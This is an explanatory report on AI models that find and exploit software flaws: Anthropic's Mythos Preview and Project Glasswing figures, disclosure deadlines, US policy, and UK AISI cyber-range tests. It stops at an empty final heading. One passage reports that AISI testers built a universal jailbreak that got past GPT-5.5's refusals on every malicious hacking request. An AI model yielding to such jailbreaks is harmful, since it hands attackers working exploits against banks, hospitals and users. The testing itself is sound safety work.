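# The AI hacking models and bank concerns behind Trump's May 2026 AI order

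## Software flaws and federal AI policy before April 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Banks, hospitals and power companies all run on software with undiscovered flaws, so a model that finds them quickly matters to everyone who depends on those services. The heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street's leaders to discuss the model, and on June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets AI developers volunteer their most powerful models for government testing before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach to AI.

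### How a flaw gets fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to crash it, break into it or steal from it. Any large program has some. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to examine the source code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. After twenty minutes, the model found a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. The error was a zero-day, a flaw that Mozilla did not know about and so had not fixed. An attacker who found it first could have tried to write an exploit, a working way of using the flaw to attack a system, before Mozilla released a fix.

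According to Anthropic's March account, three of its researchers then confirmed that the flaw was real and reported it to Mozilla with a proposed patch to fix it. Mozilla's engineers worked through this report and the many that followed, and Mozilla released most of the fixes in Firefox 148 on February 24. Under this procedure, called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's makers privately and publishes it only after a set time, usually 90 days.

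A flaw is fixed for users only once they have downloaded and installed the update, as Willis (2025) of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, pointed out. Firefox is close to the best case, since it fetches updates in the background and needs only a restart. Company computers tend to be slower. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly quick patching, and even there a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of an organization's enrolled machines, with a forced restart on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window. Some sellers also have to wait for another company's fix before they can ship an update to their own customers, as when a phone maker depends on a chip maker.

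The time between a patch's publication and its installation, which security workers call the patch gap, is dangerous because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. They can compare the software before and after, work out what was repaired, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. With Firefox the exposure starts before release, because Mozilla develops the browser in public. For the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between the public repair and the release was 19 days. WannaCry, the ransomware that locked up computers in British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had published the relevant patch.

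Flaws are also dangerous before a patch exists, and increasingly so. Google's threat analysts put the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation at 63 days in 2018. By 2024 the average was minus one day, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch was available. These averages cover only exploited flaws, and many flaws are never attacked. AI explains little of the shift toward earlier exploitation. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

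Meanwhile, defenders' median time to patch vulnerabilities rose by 11 days over a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of a large annual study of data breaches. Exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of breaches.

### The 90-day convention

Project Zero did much to make 90 days the norm. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had reported flaws and let each maker decide when to go public. Many fixes took over six months (Google Project Zero, 2019, page since updated), and some never came. So the team began giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not a patch existed. From 2021, if a maker met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing, which gave users time to install the patch. Makers mostly complied. Of the 2,131 flaws the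 team counted in July 2025, it had published 95 without a patch.

Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that one of its reports typically covers a single link in a longer chain of attack, and that turning it into something usable takes a great deal of skilled work. Anyone capable of that work, it argued, could usually have built a similar attack without the report. This argument is reasonable as long as building an attack still takes that much skilled work.

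### What AI models could do by early 2026

Finding software flaws had long been expensive. Security teams had automated part of the search with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to make it fail. But a fuzzer can run for years and still miss a flaw that appears only after an unlikely sequence of steps. Finding one of those took a person who could read the code and understand what its programmers had assumed. Writing exploits took even rarer skills. Xiao and colleagues write that when attackers used a published patch to target a vulnerability, writing the exploit delayed them most, because few people had the expertise to reconstruct a flaw from finished software. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

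In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model standard tools but no special instructions for using them. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects where fuzzers had already run for millions of hours of computing time. The team confirmed each flaw before reporting it, though the search concentrated on memory errors, which are comparatively easy to verify.

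Some programmers saw the announcement as advertising. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, posted a contrary view from a former vulnerability researcher, who suspected that vulnerability research suits language models better than any other software-engineering problem. The work is full of recurring patterns, there are many public examples to learn from, and it is clear whether an attempt has worked.

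Mozilla's response is better evidence than either opinion, because Mozilla had to decide which of Anthropic's reports deserved a fix. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs and counted 22 of them as security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. The model found the flaws in two weeks.

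Opus 4.6 was much less successful at exploiting the flaws. Anthropic's researchers gave it the vulnerabilities they had sent to Mozilla and asked for working exploits. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in usage, it produced two. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of a modern browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage when one part of the browser fails. Anthropic concluded that the model was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them", and that this gave defenders the advantage, but it thought the gap was unlikely to last very long. The company announced Mythos Preview about a month later.

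Carlini and colleagues had warned in February that 90-day disclosure windows might not hold up against the speed and volume of AI-found flaws. The windows held through the events of April to June, but later numbers suggest strain. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Makers may have fixed others without telling the company, but some serious flaws had passed their 90 days without public disclosure, and Anthropic gave the makers of the affected software another 30 days.

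Both Project Zero and Anthropic abandoned the old timetable that month. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote that Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in software where it had once found a few a year. The team dropped the extra 30 days at once, reasoning that attackers could now learn a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Its deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team chose to shorten the deadline in stages because it partly accepted software makers' objection that a sudden cut would put unfixed flaws into attackers' hands.

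Anthropic will adopt shorter disclosure deadlines from January 2027, allowing 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It reasoned that 90 days suited a time when a flaw could stay private for months, but a flaw that one model can find is now increasingly likely to be found by another. For software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure (banks, hospitals, power, water), Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the maker.

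### The administration's stance on AI rules

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when these models appeared, so policy came mostly from presidential orders. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed his own order, which promoted American leadership in AI and called for an action plan, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

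In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the secretary of commerce to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, and asked for proposals for a single federal framework that would override them. His stated reason was that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the law firm Lathrop GPM advised its clients that laws such as Colorado's and California's would stay enforceable until a court or Congress acted.

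Voluntary testing of AI models continued through all this. In August 2024, under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it as the industry's main point of contact for such tests. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed deals with CAISI for testing before release, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. CAISI needed the companies' consent to test their models and could not delay a release. Still, officials had a precedent for examining models before release that AI companies had already accepted.

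### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the administration had taken significant action against an AI company only once up to May 2026, and that company was Anthropic. The dispute was over a defence contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Months of private talks ended in a public ultimatum, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected on February 26.

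The next day, Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military systems (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries and that could stop military contractors from working with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned whether the decision was based on careful analysis or politics. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, criticized the Pentagon's threats.

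The Treasury was among the first to comply. On March 2, Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the department was ending all use of Anthropic's products and said that "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security". The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also dropped the company, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the federal housing agency did too.

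Anthropic sued. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

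On April 14, six weeks after Bessent cut off Claude, Semafor reported that the Treasury, without waiting for the judges, was seeking access to Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities.

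## What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

Most of what the public knew about Mythos Preview in April 2026 came from Anthropic. The company announced the model on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organizations access to it for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the numbers and costs the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by then, so the researchers could describe only a few of them.

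### The claims of April 7

The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other internet equipment and is known for its security. The bug would have let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and also got several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

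Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The flaw can crash a program, but Anthropic's researchers thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. The model also found other important flaws in FFmpeg over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000.

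Other flaws were more dangerous. On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider with no account complete control of a server. On Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it turned an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. One Linux attack, which started from flaws that already had patches, took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues write that a skilled researcher would once have needed days or weeks for each such flaw.

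Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives exploit writing as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The clearest comparison with an older model is a Firefox test in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic's researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway to one in another 29 attempts.

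The 181 successful attempts targeted flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, so they don't amount to 181 new ways into Firefox. The test environment again lacked the browser's sandbox, so none of the exploits could have taken over a real user's computer on its own. Carlini and colleagues also report a separate exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That is a much stronger claim, but they withheld the details.

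In another test, Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from one to five. At level five, the attacker fully controls what the program does next. In roughly 7,000 attempts, Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate programs, which is a small share of 7,000 attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. All ten programs were fully patched, so installing every available update would not have protected their users.

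The model also lowered the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Epoch AI, a research institute, later collected results from about fifteen security benchmarks and agreed that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

### Where the ability came from

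Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute its hacking abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. This is plausible, since both tasks begin with working out what a program does when something unexpected happens.

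The word "explicitly" limits Anthropic's claim about training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the broader claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. The model's training data certainly included material about hacking. When researchers asked it to exploit some known Linux flaws, it occasionally referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. That is one reason Anthropic emphasized zero-days, which the model could not have memorized from its training data. Nobody outside the company could inspect that data to check Anthropic's claim about training.

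If the claim is right, leaving out special training in hacking, whether by a developer's choice or at a government's request, would not prevent these abilities, because no leading developer is going to stop improving its models at coding. Other developers should therefore reach the same abilities whether they aim for them or not, and one company's decision to withhold a model only delays their spread. Anthropic itself predicted on May 22 that many AI companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an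 opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They pointed to fuzzers, which seemed likely to help attackers when they were new but now do much of the routine work of securing open-source software. A developer with a good model can fix flaws before releasing the code, so attackers can't exploit them. The researchers were less confident about the transition, while old code is still in use. During that period, finding flaws with a model protects people only if someone fixes them before attackers get a similar model.

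### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Six weeks later, on May 22, Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first detailed figures on fixing the flaws. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
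| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that proved real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. About 91 percent of the flaws they checked were real, and 62 percent were both real and as serious as the model had suggested. Anthropic applied that 62 percent to all 6,202 flaws to reach its estimate of nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code.

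The estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, and people had checked only 28 percent. In April, Carlini and colleagues said they sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. If the reviewers were still working in that order, the remaining flaws would tend to be less severe and 3,900 would be too high. Even half that many serious flaws would be a lot for volunteers to fix.

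The last two rows of the table don't follow directly from the ones above. Some maintainers had asked for reports before a human had checked them, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked findings, 175 of which the model rated high or critical. The 530 reported flaws include those 175. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 percent. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, and maintainers still had much of the usual 90 days left. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

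Later figures show that the first reason, the 90-day window, explains only part of the delay. Counting flaws of every severity, Anthropic had reported 1,596 by May 22 and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent. By November 2 the share had risen only to 12 percent, with 629 patches for 5,087 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40 percent of those flaws in more than five months. This comparison is rough, because some of the May reports may have been duplicates and the count misses silent patches.

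Money and staff make a large difference to how quickly flaws are patched. One of the most serious flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked entirely legitimate to customers. The company behind the library has patched the flaw and says it takes 36 hours on average to fix a reported vulnerability. The average for the high and critical flaws that Mythos Preview found was two weeks. Companies working on their own code were faster still, with no outside maintainer to persuade and no disclosure procedure to follow. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

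Anthropic's backlog of unreported suspected flaws grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November. In June, Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything on its list. Some suspected flaws are false alarms that don't need reporting, but the list has since grown from 23,019 to 37,966.

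Anthropic responded in October by launching a free scanning service that sends reports directly from its models to projects that sign up, so more maintainers can get them without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic had sent unreviewed reports before the launch. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that contractors were checking every report by hand before it went out, but seven in ten of the reports sent by May 22 had gone out unchecked, at the maintainers' request.

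This saves Anthropic's reviewers time and hands the work to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, published 34 reports from the service. Of these, they had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On October 26, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was getting too many reports from all sources, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). Anyone who finds such a flaw now has to post it publicly, where attackers can also read it.

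### How serious the flaws were

Anthropic's April report had suggested that the model rated severity very accurately. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave the same rating as the model (low, medium, high or critical) in 89 percent of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

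The 62 percent in the May update measures something different from April's much higher figure. It is the share of flaws the model rated high or critical that turned out to be both real and that serious. False alarms and real flaws that reviewers downgrade to medium count against the model. A critical flaw downgraded to high counts as a success, although in April it would have counted as a disagreement.

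False alarms explain less than a third of the shortfall. Even among the 1,587 real flaws, reviewers rated only 69 percent high or critical, so the 198 reports in April probably weren't typical of what followed. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for review first, and it is easier to agree on the severity of a plainly dangerous flaw.

The company's November dashboard shows 88 percent exact agreement over 1,868 findings, close to April's figure. But it covers only reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report, which probably leaves out findings that reviewers rejected. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement had recovered. Reviewers agreed that 96 percent of the listed flaws Claude had rated high or critical were that serious, compared with 62 percent in May.

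Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less than the security firms did. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which the model doesn't see when it rates an entry. A maintainer may know, for instance, that hardly anyone runs the affected part of the program, which is useful for deciding what to patch first.

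In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the share of true positives includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Both are real errors in the code, but reporting them may not make anyone safer. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said that five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview came down to one low-severity vulnerability after hours of checking. Five findings in one heavily tested program prove little about thousands of others, but they show how much work it can take to tell whether a confirmed report describes a flaw worth fixing.

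Much of the April claim still holds after these deductions. By May 22, about six weeks after the announcement, people had confirmed 1,094 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software alone, with most of the list still unchecked. The announcement's "thousands" and the May estimate of nearly 3,900 are both extrapolations, but the May estimate is based on almost nine times as many reviewed reports.

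### What the partners found

In addition to the work on open-source projects, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing used the model on their own software. By May 22 they had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and most had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model on Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla's number is more informative than Cloudflare's because it counts flaws that engineers thought were worth fixing and then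 fixed.

Other large companies showed signs of the same thing. A release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft said its patch numbers would keep growing for some time. The companies' customers, including banks, therefore had many more updates to test and install.

Anthropic also reported that a partner bank, which it did not name, had used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The case had little to do with software flaws, but it gave Anthropic an example of the model protecting a bank's money when most discussion was about the danger to banks.

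The total of ten thousand is the least reliable number in the May update. Each partner judged its own findings by its own standards, and the update doesn't give the number they had patched. Companies rarely publish the flaws their own engineers find and fix, so outsiders may never be able to count them.

### What outsiders could check

Because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched in April, nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could tell how many of the thousands reported were real, how severe they were, or whether the claim about every major operating system and browser was true. DeepLearning.AI noted in its article that Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. It wrote that Anthropic's caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt", and recalled that OpenAI had drawn attention to an early language model in 2019 by withholding it as too dangerous.

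Partners could not easily provide the missing details, because their agreements with Anthropic kept their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic loosened these terms in May to let partners share findings with other companies, governments and the press, and that the partners had originally asked for the confidentiality.

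Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of the flaws, since attackers could have used them until the software's makers fixed the flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an April post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, acknowledged that this was largely the kind of responsible disclosure researchers had long wanted. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy" in how few flaws had patches, and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem.

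Anthropic had published cryptographic commitments so that others could check its claims later. A program called a hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the document, or write a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic wrote up a flaw, published only the string, and promised to release the document once the flaw was fixed. Anyone could then run the hash function on the document and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April.

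The April report contained fifteen such strings, for documents including attacks on browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and encryption software. But a commitment proves only that a document existed on a certain date. Carlini and colleagues conceded that readers couldn't tell whether the files were empty. Even if all fifteen documents are sound, they can't establish that thousands of others exist.

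Anthropic promised to open each commitment within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so those for flaws reported by the day of the announcement were due by August 20. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened all fifteen. One covered a flaw in an unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate from the computer they run on. Anthropic has since published a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's software for this job, that fits the description and may be the same one.

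Anthropic opened the ledger on May 22, extending the method to thousands of flaws. In early June, it listed only 27 fixed findings and left out the one flaw that the April report had identified by its number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Ten findings had already passed the 90-day limit unpublished, and 168 more were due to pass it within a month. Garrity called the next 30 days the real test of whether Anthropic meant to follow its policy. The company did not update the ledger again until about the start of September.

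Many of the promised disclosures have since appeared. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic's dashboard listed more than 90 public CVE records, including the flaw missing in June. The records include flaws in widely used software such as Linux, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. Outsiders can read what was wrong in each case and, where Anthropic has opened the ledger entry, check it against the earlier commitment. Most entries still omit the software's name. In April, Anthropic had also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Its May 22 update met that deadline but consisted mostly of totals.

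The totals have caused confusion. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws on the ledger in November, and Poireault (2026) reported that number to the security industry in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 includes only findings marked "fixed" on the ledger. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The dashboard total is therefore the better count of patches, though it comes from Anthropic.

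By the dashboard's own definition, the some 1,650 duplicates on the ledger are mostly cases in which Anthropic had listed the same flaw twice. VulnCheck also took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Its September review offers better evidence for that worry. It found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, which means someone else had found the flaws first, and that person could as easily have been an attacker.

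VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026 up to early November. It knew of attacks using only two of them, and argued that the danger had been exaggerated. But Anthropic reported these flaws privately so that makers could fix them before attackers knew about them. If that worked, there would be few attacks, so the low number is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had had the model first.

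## What outside testers found in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access. AISI gave Mythos Preview and its rivals the same tasks and counted how often each model succeeded, rather than working through Anthropic's list of undisclosed flaws. At the end of the month, it also published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

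### Puzzles and simulated networks

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute had 95 of them that spring, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. They cover skills such as attacking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four difficulty levels, based on the experience a person would need. The easiest puzzles suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security. Expert puzzles typically require ten or more years in the field, and no model could complete one before April 2025.

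Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing a whole attack. The model gets an objective and has to carry out the attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps but ends in an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station or a waterworks.

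### Results from April and May

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Expert puzzles passed | The Last Ones finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 | No |
| End of April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | No |
| End of April | Mythos Preview, for comparison | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | No |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
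| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | No |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial controls, so the failure is poor evidence about whether it could attack the controls themselves.

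GPT-5.5's results came out about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Both scored far higher than GPT-5.4, which got 52.4 percent.

It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73 to 68.6 percent between the two reports. AISI may have rerun the test or changed some of the puzzles, and either could easily move the score that far. The later scores would fit 21 expert puzzles tried five times each. If so, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 of 105 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 75. A score of 73 percent would be about 77 successes.

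Ten attempts at a range are even less useful for ranking two models. A model that finishes three runs in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would get different scores in about four out of five ten-run comparisons. GPT-5.5's own score went from two successes in April to three in May. The April runs show only that both models could finish The Last Ones.

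AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports May results for a newer checkpoint, or later saved version, of Mythos Preview. This version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. It also succeeded six times on The Last Ones, compared with three for the earlier version. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version did better on both ranges, which is harder to attribute to luck.

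The difference between versions of Mythos Preview confused the public debate. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had used a weaker internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had the stronger version, so AISI's April figures probably understated what their model could do.

Anthropic had expected a longer lead. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, and OpenAI had already released it to the public with safeguards against malicious requests.

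AISI's testers got past those safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's refusals. It took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its protections. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final version worked.

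### How fast the abilities were growing

AISI measures progress by the length of the puzzles that models can solve reliably, counted in the time a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold.

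Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell by how much. Only six of its puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its cap on tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI needed harder puzzles to find out where either model would start to fail. In May, it left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

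The 4.7-month figure is uncertain because experts had timed only a little over a third of the puzzles, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. But leaving out any one model still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers found similar doubling times using different tasks. AISI calculated 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact rate matters less to a bank than that all these estimates are in months, because large organizations often plan their security spending a year or more ahead.

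### What this meant for a bank and for a small firm

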